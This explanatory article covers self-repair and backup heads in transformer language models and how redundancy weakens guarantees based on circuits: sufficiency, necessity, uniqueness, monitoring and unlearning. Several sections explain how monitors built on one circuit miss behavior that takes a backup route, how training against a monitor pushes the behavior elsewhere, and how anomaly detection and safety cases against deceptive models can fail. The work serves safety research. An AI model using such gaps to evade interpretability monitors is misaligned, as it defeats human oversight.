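# Self-repair and backup components: what redundancy inside neural networks does to guarantees about circuits

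## Circuits, ablation and guarantees: the background

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a neural network make up for the loss of an earlier part. Researchers came across it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals which parts compute a given behavior, and how. They call these parts and the connections between them a circuit. They usually test a proposed circuit by removing pieces of the network and watching the output. In language models, the output often changes much less than they expect because other parts take over. Self-repair is therefore a problem for guarantees based on circuits, such as a proof that a model answers correctly on every input of some class. The proof has to hold for the whole network as it runs, including the parts nobody has identified.

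### The transformer as a sum

Most of the work on self-repair concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token position separately. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 attention layers.

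No layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They also show that the heads within one layer contribute independently: the usual formula joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies by one large matrix, but this equals a sum with one term per head. If aˡ and mˡ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at depth l, and z⁰ is the embedding, the stream after the last layer L is

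zᴸ = z⁰ + Σₗ (aˡ + mˡ).

To get a prediction, the model rescales this vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which yields one score, or logit, for each possible next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step out for a 7-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family:

logits = zᴸ G W_U / σ(zᴸ),

where σ(zᴸ) is the root-mean-square size of the vector's entries and G is a learned diagonal matrix. GPT-2's version, layer norm, also subtracts the mean. As long as σ stays fixed, the logits are a plain sum with one contribution per component, a component being anything that adds its output to the stream (a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron). This is why it makes sense to speak of how much one head adds to the score for "Mary".

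Two features of this design complicate removing a component. First, the factor σ depends on the whole vector, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Second, information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues note, so later heads can usually read whatever an earlier head read from it.

### Removing a component

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else. The experimenter has to choose the replacement because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no null value to use. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input. Rarer options include optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as using the constant that minimizes the model's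 loss.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The average can matter a lot because later layers may rely on it as a constant offset. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspect this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results. Resampling keeps the output within the range the component actually produces, but brings in information from another input. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and saw substantial variation between replacements.

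How much the choice of ablation matters depends on whether the test removes the circuit or keeps only the circuit. When the experiment in *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that its method had picked out for a prediction, the three kinds of ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases under zero ablation and in 3 percent under resampling. The proposed explanation is that the rest of the model contains components that work against the answer, and zeroing removes their effect. A circuit can therefore look sufficient partly because the test has removed what worked against it, so a claim that a circuit "works alone" is incomplete without saying what replaced the rest of the model.

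There are also two ways to score a removal. Let Y be the logit of the correct answer:

- direct effect = Y(intact model) − Y(component replaced, all other components held at their intact outputs)
- total effect = Y(intact model) − Y(component replaced, all later components recomputed)

The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's score. With σ fixed, it can be computed from the component's output and W_U without rerunning the later layers. (McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in their formal definitions, so their signs are reversed.) One would expect an important component's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing the component takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depended on it.

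McGrath and colleagues give a toy model in which this expectation fails. Let the output be y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u. Suppose f is 0 when x = u, and u otherwise. Now set x to 0. With f held at its old value, the output falls from u to 0, so the direct effect is u. With f recomputed, f supplies the missing u and the total effect is 0. This is self-repair in its simplest form. Now suppose instead that f(x, u) = −x, so that f always cancels x. The direct effect is again u and the total effect again 0, but f has not replaced x's contribution, because the output was already 0 before x was removed. They call this pattern erasure. A gap between direct and total effect is therefore a sign that the network has responded to the removal, but does not by itself show that a backup exists.

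### The indirect object task and its 26 heads

The standard test case, from Wang and colleagues, is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averages 3.56, and the right name has the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

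A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together implement roughly this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes. In the usual notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
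| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
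| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Add little normally, and supply the name once the name movers are gone |

The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test when the sign of their output is flipped. It is less clear why a model would contain them. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's predictions, which limits the loss when it is wrong. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes them as suppressing names that earlier components have already begun to copy.

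The backups are a looser group. Wang and colleagues found them only because the model kept naming Mary after all three name movers had been removed. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 percent after the removal, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two favor the subject. So "backup" describes how a head responds to one particular removal, not a distinct kind of head that one could recognize by inspection.

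The published circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers, the normalization and the embeddings running in all their experiments, and the model fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first. "The circuit alone" therefore means 26 heads, at the token positions where they act, plus all the parts left running. A guarantee about the circuit follows the same convention unless otherwise stated.

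### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues evaluate a circuit C inside a model M using F(C), the average logit difference when they mean-ablate every head outside C. They take the means over sentences with three unrelated names in place of the repeated pair, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. They then use F to define three criteria for the circuit.

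A circuit C is **faithful** to the model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit, this difference is 0.46, or 13 percent of F(M), which is 3.56. Because F is an average over sentences, a circuit could in principle score well while disagreeing with the model on many of them.

**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of C, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the whole model without K. The circuit must therefore still match the model when both lose the same components.

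**Minimality** requires that C contain no unnecessary components. For each component v in C, there must be a set K of other components in C such that removing v after removing K changes F substantially, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Faithfulness alone is too weak a criterion. Suppose a model runs two identical, separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, in parallel and succeeds if either does. C₁ is then perfectly faithful. But if we remove K = C₁ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and fails, while the model still contains C₂ and succeeds, so the completeness gap is as large as it can be. The complete circuit is C₁ ∪ C₂, which counts as minimal only because the definition allows other components to be removed first. Deleting one component v of C₁ from the union changes nothing while C₂ is intact, but causes failure once C₂ has been removed.

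A full check of completeness requires testing every subset of the circuit. Even ignoring token positions, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the gap between the circuit and the full model. The greedy search did find large gaps. For minimality, they needed only one suitable subset K per component, and every component in the circuit had an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference.

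### What a guarantee is, and how to build one from parts

All the figures above are measurements on samples. A formal guarantee is a theorem about a particular network, and it comes in two common forms. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on average performance: for a model M, a distribution D of inputs x with correct answers l, and a scoring function f, they establish

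E[f(l, M(x))] ≥ b

for some number b. Running the model on every possible input gives the best possible b and an enormous proof. At the other extreme, a proof that examines nothing yields a bound that is true and worthless. They hope that knowledge of the model's mechanism can buy something in between. Such a bound tolerates individual failures as long as they are rare enough.

The other form of guarantee allows no exceptions. In the standard verification problem, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe it in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the verifier is given a set of allowed inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and must prove that no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. They apply the same idea to circuits. They fix the complement (everything outside the circuit) at chosen values, then require the circuit to be faithful on every input in a continuous region, rather than on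 average over the sample, meaning that its output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full model's output.

Proofs of this kind quickly become demanding as networks grow. Software verification has long dealt with this problem by proving things about the parts and combining the results. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, describe the classical version, assume-guarantee reasoning. Its basic statement is a contract that a module ensures a property P under an assumption A about its surroundings. They call a rule for combining such statements sound if its conclusion holds whenever its premises do.

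For two neural modules in sequence, where the output of N₁ is the input of N₂, the simplest rule is:

1. If the input satisfies A, the output of N₁ satisfies G.
2. If the input of N₂ satisfies G, its output satisfies P.
3. Therefore, if the input satisfies A, the output of the whole satisfies P.

The rule is sound because, by the first premise, any input that meets A gives an intermediate value that meets G, and by the second, that value gives a final output that meets P.

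In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues apply this rule inside single networks. In their small example, input x₁ lies between −2 and 2, input x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and they want to prove that output y₁ exceeds output y₂. They cut the network at a layer with two neurons and look for a G that bounds both. Ranges of ±5 and ±10 are easy to prove for the first half but too loose to prove the property for the second half. Ranges of ±2 and ±4, which they get from sampled runs, are too tight, because some allowed inputs produce values outside them. With ±4 and ±7, they can prove both premises, so the property holds for the whole network.

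The method requires the boundary between modules to be a cut of the network's computation graph, so that nothing reaches N₂ except through the values that G describes. The full residual stream between two layers of a transformer meets this condition, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit do not, because information can also pass through the residual stream and the other 118 heads.

The rule applies however N₁ brings about G, but a circuit is a claim about how a model produces a behavior. If the name movers produce the right answer, but eight other heads would produce it if the name movers were removed, which statements about the name movers can still serve as premises? More generally, what happens to a guarantee based on a circuit when the model can produce the behavior in more than one way?

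## Deciding what the guarantee claims about the circuit

Whether backup heads undermine a guarantee about the name movers depends on what the guarantee claims. A statement such as "these three heads supply the name" can stand for any of five claims:

1. Performance: the intact model behaves well on a stated set of inputs.
2. Sufficiency: the circuit still produces the behavior when other values replace the complement's outputs.
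3. Necessity: the behavior fails when someone removes the circuit.
4. Uniqueness: no other circuit produces the behavior, so if the circuit is silent, the behavior is absent.
5. Replaceability: a developer can edit the circuit or swap in a new one without affecting the rest of the network, provided the new version meets a stated contract.

In a network with no redundancy, these claims tend to be true together, so it is easy to prove one and then rely on another. A single backup component is enough to make one claim true and another false.

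### A network with one backup

Let a signal s be either 0 or 1. Head A reads s and writes a = 3s. Head B sits in a later layer, reads both s and A's output, and writes

b = 3·max(0, s − a/3).

The score is a + b, and the behavior of interest is a score of 3 when s = 1 and 0 when s = 0. In the intact network a/3 always equals s, so B always writes 0. Removing a head means setting its output to 0, which gives these scores:

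| Network | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 3 |
| Without A | 0 | 3 |
| Without B | 0 | 3 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 |

So {A} and {B} are each sufficient, and neither is necessary. When s = 1, A has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0, which is complete self-repair. B is a backup component because it adds nothing until A is removed.

A little algebra shows how far the repair reaches. If an experimenter forces A's output to some value a, the score becomes

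a + max(0, 3s − a) = max(a, 3s).

B makes up any shortfall below 3s but doesn't correct an excess, so the outcome of an ablation depends on the replacement value. If both inputs are equally common, mean ablation sets a to 1.5, which raises the score at s = 0 from 0 to 1.5. Resampling can set a to 3 when s = 0, which raises the score from 0 to 3. These errors come from the values the experimenter put in A's place, though they could be mistaken for evidence that the network needs A. A necessity claim, like a sufficiency claim, therefore has to include what replaced the missing part.

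### Performance of the intact model

The performance claim for this network is that the score equals 3s on both inputs. Someone who had found only head A could prove half of this claim, that the score is at least 3s, because A writes 3s and B's formula never gives a negative number. They wouldn't need to know what B is for.

This theorem is about the original network, and each deletion produces a different one. The theorem is therefore consistent with still getting a score of 3 after deleting A, and with getting 0 after deleting both heads. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues work the same way. Each consists of a computation that takes a model's weights and returns a number, and an argument that this number is no higher than the model's true average score, whatever the weights. Getting a bound for a model with a head deleted requires running the computation again on the altered weights.

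The theorem also holds if the repair happens in ordinary use. Suppose A falls short on some normal input and B compensates. B's response is then part of the function the theorem describes, and the weights determine it just as they determine A's output. Self-repair therefore cannot falsify a sound theorem about the intact model.

Self-repair can expose an unsound argument. A prover who writes "b = 0, because B did nothing in our samples" has assumed a premise instead of proving it, and an ablation that activates B shows that the premise needs a proof. Self-repair can also make a sound bound loose. But the more common limit on a performance theorem is that it covers only the weights and inputs specified in it, so further training voids it whether or not the network has backups.

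### Sufficiency

Redundancy doesn't invalidate a sufficiency claim either. But a proof that {A} suffices is no evidence that {B} is insufficient, because the proof replaces B's output and so doesn't cover what B could do.

Researchers can prove sufficiency, at least for small networks. Hadad and colleagues compared circuits checked on sampled inputs with circuits checked by a formal verifier. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, only 19.2 percent of the circuits checked on samples stayed faithful throughout the region around their inputs, while all the verified ones did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, at about 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

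They also define a stricter property, patching robustness, which requires the circuit to match the model for any values the complement could take on some allowed input. This property does distinguish the two heads of the toy network. {A} passes because B only ever writes 0 in the intact network. {B} fails because B can make up for too little output from A but can't cancel too much. If s = 0 and A's output is set to 3, the value A writes on the other input, the score is 3 instead of 0.

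A network can contain more than one circuit that does the same task with no idle parts, as another example from Hadad and colleagues shows. Six nodes read two bits, x₁ and x₂, and output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". Combining all six with ⊕ gives x₂. The first node alone also gives x₂, and so do the second and fourth combined. These two circuits share no nodes, and each stops working if it loses any part.

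### Necessity, and removing a capability

In the toy network, A accounts for the whole score when the network is intact, but this doesn't show that A is necessary. Inferring that there would be no score without A wrongly assumes that B's output stays at 0 when A's output changes.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this mistake to an old problem in philosophy. On the counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle. But the theory doesn't count her throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller treats backup heads as an example. He says simple ablation would reveal the first cause and miss the second. In the toy network,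 that is true only of direct effects. The total effect of removing either head is 0, so a researcher who looks only at total effects will miss both.

Two components can also be redundant by producing the same result at the same time. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated this in large language models, where several contributions to a result usually add up instead of duplicating each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that comes close, in which the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has interchangeable pathways that write the answer token at the same time.

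Hadad and colleagues show that, if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, removing a set of components disables a behavior exactly when the set contains at least one member of every sufficient circuit. In the toy network, the only such set is {A, B}. A developer who has found only one working circuit therefore can't be sure what to delete, because the deletion must also include a component from every circuit that nobody has found.

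In the six-node example, deleting the first node from the whole network leaves a constant output of 0. The second and fourth nodes would give the right answer by themselves, but the other remaining nodes cancel them out. The first node is therefore necessary in the intact network, even though it is not the only sufficient circuit. However, if a circuit is the only one that can produce a behavior, it must also be necessary, because whatever remains after its removal cannot produce that behavior.

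Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested necessity statistically by removing a circuit and checking whether the remaining network's score on each input was independent of the intact model's score. If the circuit does all the relevant computation, the remaining network's score should carry no information about the intact model's. The toy network fails this test as badly as possible, because its score without A matches its intact score on every input. Of four published circuits, only an induction circuit for continuing repeated sequences in a small transformer passed. The IOI circuit and the circuits for predicting a later year and completing a Python function's documentation failed.

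A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real dependence. A circuit can also fail the test and still matter a great deal. In a less strict test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random connections from outside it. The name movers of the IOI circuit are a more extreme case. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

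This matters for attempts to remove dangerous capabilities. A developer who finds head A, deletes it and confirms that it is gone does not yet know whether the score has changed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that mechanistic understanding could help verify that a model has really unlearned a capability. That would require understanding everything that remains in the model after the deletion.

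One way around the problem is to train the model so that the chosen parameters are necessary. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers the target knowledge into designated parameters, which the developer later erases. The method assumes that little of the knowledge ends up elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, this leakage decreased as models grew.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes a trained model and trains it further to concentrate a behavior in a few connections. Cutting the resulting circuit reduced performance from 1.00 to 0.00 on an induction task, while cutting random connections left it at 0.96. On a grammatical agreement task, cutting the circuit reduced performance from 0.74 to 0.22. These results support the claim that the circuits are necessary in the retrained models on the inputs tested, but they do not show that the same circuits were necessary before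 the retraining.

A circuit can be necessary for a behavior and still be a poor target for removal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components overlap heavily across unrelated tasks, largely because they contain the same MLP layers. Deleting such a circuit may well disable many other behaviors along with the intended one.

### Uniqueness, and reading silence as absence

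*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit ε-faithful if it keeps the model's performance on a task to within a tolerance ε, and calls the model's circuits non-unique if two different ones are ε-faithful. Taken literally, this definition is very easy to satisfy, since adding one idle connection to a faithful circuit produces a second. The stronger definition requires the two circuits to have little overlap. If we count heads instead of connections, {A} and {B} have no overlap.

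Suppose an operator monitors only A and takes a = 0 to mean that the behavior is absent. This works in the toy network because a = 0 only when s = 0, and then the score is 0. The operator can prove this about the intact network by checking both inputs, without assuming that A is unique, which it isn't. "Whenever a = 0, the score is 0" is a performance claim, and once it is proved, self-repair cannot make it false.

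The operator can go wrong by inferring this fact from the circuit instead. Suppose a second input u, usually 0, switches A off, so that a = 3s(1 − u). If every test has u = 0, the monitor makes no errors in testing. But when s = 1 and u = 1, A writes 0 and B writes 3, so the behavior occurs while the monitor reads zero. The operator reasoned that the behavior must be absent because A is the circuit for it and A is inactive. That conclusion also requires that nothing else can produce the behavior.

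Training against the monitor could create the same problem. The score is max(a, 3s), so lowering a from 3 to 0 leaves the score unchanged when s = 1. A penalty on A's activity would therefore train the network to use B.

Inferences of this kind come up in proposals for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) considers a safety case based on understanding the model's internals. It starts from the premise that the algorithms behind deceptive and honest behavior should differ, in which case a good enough tool could tell them apart. But a model could have several deceptive algorithms, and finding that a known one is inactive does not rule out the others. The paper also describes a more ambitious hope, enumerative safety, which would justify claiming that the model will stay safe in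 deployment even on unfamiliar inputs. That would require a nearly complete inventory of what the model can do.

Other writers on safety cases acknowledge this gap. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates interpretability arguments as moderately strong at best, partly because it is hard to rule out that the tools have missed some unintended reasoning. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Roger Grosse has sketched three possible safety cases on Anthropic's alignment blog, one of which relies on mechanistic interpretability. He says that none of them fully deals with the risk of sabotage (*Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*).

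Mechanistic anomaly detection looks similar but makes a different assumption. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The predicted picture can look right because the diamond is still there or because a thief has tampered with the cameras. ARC proposes explaining why the picture looks right on a trusted set of examples, then checking whether it looks right for the same reason on each new example.

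ARC allows for more than one good reason. In the simplest version of its approach, several separate mechanisms each account for some share of the behavior on the trusted set. The developer picks a small number ε, larger than the share that bad mechanisms could have. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior counts as "plausibly good". For a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the output least well, and raises an alarm if that set explains too little.

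Suppose A accounts for 99.9 percent of the behavior on the trusted set, B accounts for 0.1 percent, and ε is 1 percent. Then A alone is a plausibly good set. If B produces the score on a new input, A explains none of it, and the detector raises an alarm. A monitor that watches only A would have reported no problem. Redundancy therefore makes the A-only monitor miss cases, and it makes the anomaly detector raise false alarms whenever a harmless backup takes over. ARC regards a related kind of false alarm as a serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, the detector may flag a clever new defense against theft as readily as it flags tampering.

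The method does assume that someone can separate a model's mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this requires confidence about what counts as a single mechanism, and that popular methods based on sparse features identify which features are active, not which mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to avoid naming any circuit. It estimates how far two inputs depend on the same parameters, and treats a test input as suspect if this overlap with the trusted set is too small.

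Results from anomaly detection are mixed so far. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all their models and tasks. They think the approach may suit low-stakes uses. In a later outline of its research, ARC lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

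### Replaceability

If a developer replaces A with a new head that also writes exactly 3s, nothing else in the toy network changes, because B receives the same input as before. A contract that fixes A's output at 3s is safe but strict. A looser contract would require only that the final score be 3 when s = 1.

Suppose one engineer wants to simplify A and another B. The first replaces A with a constant 0, tests the network and gets a score of 3. The second does the same to B in a separate copy and also gets 3. Both replacements meet the loose contract, but when the engineers merge their changes, the score is 0. Each test result holds only while the other head is unchanged, and that condition is missing from both contracts. One remedy is to write a single contract for both heads.

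An edit meant to change the behavior can also work in one direction and have no effect in the other. If a developer tries to lower the score to 2 by changing A to write 2s, B supplies the missing 1 and the score stays at 3. Changing A to write 4s does raise the score to 4. Mueller suggests that redundancy of this general kind may help explain a 2023 result in which the components that mattered most under causal tests were not the best places to edit a model's knowledge.

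Making a circuit small does not make the effects of its connections independent. The training method in *Circuit Condensation* can reduce a behavior to a handful of connections, few enough to test every subset. Yet across 48 training runs and 169,476 ablations, every circuit the method produced had at least one pair of connections whose effects depended on each other. Testing one connection at a time therefore cannot establish that the connections are safe to change separately.

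### Uses that need less

Much of what people do with circuits never depends on uniqueness. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a weakness. It relies on noticing which name occurs twice, so they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name as well. In one example, "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The prediction would have been just as useful if the model had had ten more backups. (Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the weakness without the circuit.)

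An incomplete monitor can also be useful, as long as nobody treats the absence of an alarm as proof that the behavior is absent. Sleeper agents are models that behave normally until a trigger sets off hidden bad behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have detected this behavior from a model's activations. Such a monitor needs a signature that is reliable when it appears, but it can still miss other routes to the same behavior. This is one reason the review recommends interpretability as one layer of defense among several. The review also reports that researchers have not agreed on whether anyone would need to understand the mechanism if they could guarantee safety in some other way.

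A performance proof can hold even when researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points to a case where two research groups gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. A monitor built on the wrong explanation could track the wrong thing. A compact proof built on it would still be sound if every step were correct, though its bound would probably be weaker, since Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds.

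Mueller is more concerned about incomplete circuits. He rejects, as a general rule, the argument that missing a few components is acceptable if it lets the search finish. Networks may encode some kinds of behavior more redundantly than others, and ablation would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds. This may be tolerable for an engineer predicting failures, but it is a serious objection for someone who wants to certify that a model lacks a particular behavior, because that behavior may be one of the redundant ones.

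In the toy network, a guarantee can recover something like uniqueness by targeting s, the signal both heads read. An operator who monitors s instead of A cannot miss the behavior, and a developer who blocks s removes it. Real models sometimes have such shared signals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, in which a single direction representing the subject's grammatical number drives verb agreement in both English and Spanish. But the guarantee depends on every route passing through the shared signal. Mueller sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks among neurons or attention heads. The full residual stream is one, but it is much harder to interpret.

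## Measuring whether the network repairs the loss of a circuit

In the toy network, head B's formula makes it compensate fully for the loss of head A. Nobody writes such formulas for a trained model, so researchers have to measure how much repair takes place by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect.

### The calculation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, set out a procedure for a single attention head and a single prediction:

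1. Run the intact model. Record the logit of the correct next token and the head's direct effect on it.
2. Replace the head's output, let every later layer recompute, and record both numbers again.
3. Subtract the old numbers from the new ones. This gives Δlogit, the change in the answer's score, and ΔDE, the change in the head's own direct effect.
4. Compute self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

In the terms used earlier, self-repair is the direct effect of the removal (−ΔDE) minus its total effect (−Δlogit).

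Their worked example is a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After the replacement it adds roughly nothing, so ΔDE is −0.5. But the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that the rest of the network restored 60 percent of what the head had supplied. Other outcomes for the same head would read as follows:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
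|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model predicts better without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later parts depended on the head and now do worse |

Rushing and Nanda first shift all the logits so that they average zero, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability but would otherwise look like repair or damage. They also compute direct effects with the normalization factor from the intact run, so any change in that factor counts toward self-repair. For a whole circuit, the same calculation adds up the direct effects of the components and compares the sum with the fall in the score when all the components are removed together.

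The formula works best for components at the end of a circuit, which write the answer directly. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit mostly steer the name movers' attention. If another head took over part of the steering, the total effect would shrink, but it could still exceed the small direct effect, and the result would look like breakage rather than repair. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such indirect roles. As in the earlier case of erasure, a positive result does not necessarily mean that a backup exists.

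### How the backups take over from the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed the name movers to check whether they had overlooked any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, as mentioned earlier. When they repeated the test that had first identified the name movers, they found new heads writing the name.

This experiment showed that the total effect was small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups take over. On its prompts, the intact model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Removing the three name movers reduced this difference to 2.29, a loss of 11 percent, while the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

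The rise alone does not prove that the backups kept the margin up, because something else could have done so. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers again while holding the eight backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57 (± 0.09), which matches the backups' starting contribution only by coincidence. So the margin falls by 0.28 when the backups can respond and by about 0.85 when they cannot.

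Freezing the backups reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about half the 1.11 logits they had added. The two figures can differ because later components also react to the freezing. Even with the backups frozen, the model preferred the right name by about 1.7 logits, so other parts of the network also support the behavior.

The control for this experiment is somewhat noisy. Freezing eight randomly chosen heads caused an average loss of 0.27, with a spread of 0.37, so some random sets probably mattered as much as the backups. Two other results strengthen the case. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the backups responded more, while the response of matched random heads stayed flat. Removing the name movers and backups together also did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, because each group compensates for some of the damage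 when only the other is removed. If the heads contributed independently, that ratio would be 1.

### Removing whole layers: the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues left open whether any of this happens outside their one task in one small model. McGrath and colleagues ran into it while trying to automate ablation studies on a much larger one, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. (They admit that the name is not quite accurate, since the model usually ends up with less than it started with.)

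They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". For each prompt they replaced the output of one entire attention layer at the last token with its output on other prompts, and averaged the results over 15 replacements. They scored the token that the intact model considered most likely. They then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

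compensation = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before), summed over later layers.

As Rushing and Nanda's breakdown shows, this is the same quantity as self-repair except for the contribution of the final normalization.

In the plotted examples, ablating an attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the remaining attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. Across the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

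At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation explained 92 percent of the variation, so the compensation was highly predictable. But it was incomplete for every layer past the thirteenth, where the slope of the line was below 1, meaning that later layers restored less than the ablation removed. The relationship was weak in the early layers, which have almost no direct effect to restore, and in the last layers, which have few or no later layers to compensate for them.

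The study also tested Wang and colleagues' guess that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla-type model was trained without dropout but repaired itself anyway. Dropout is therefore not required for self-repair, though it could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2 small.

Removing an entire attention layer is a crude intervention, however. A layer contains many heads with unrelated functions, and the network might not respond to losing one head as it does to losing all of them. Factual recall is also only a small part of what a language model does.

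### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda's own experiments addressed both concerns. They resample-ablated heads one at a time while models processed ordinary text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for other models, including Llama 7B. For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

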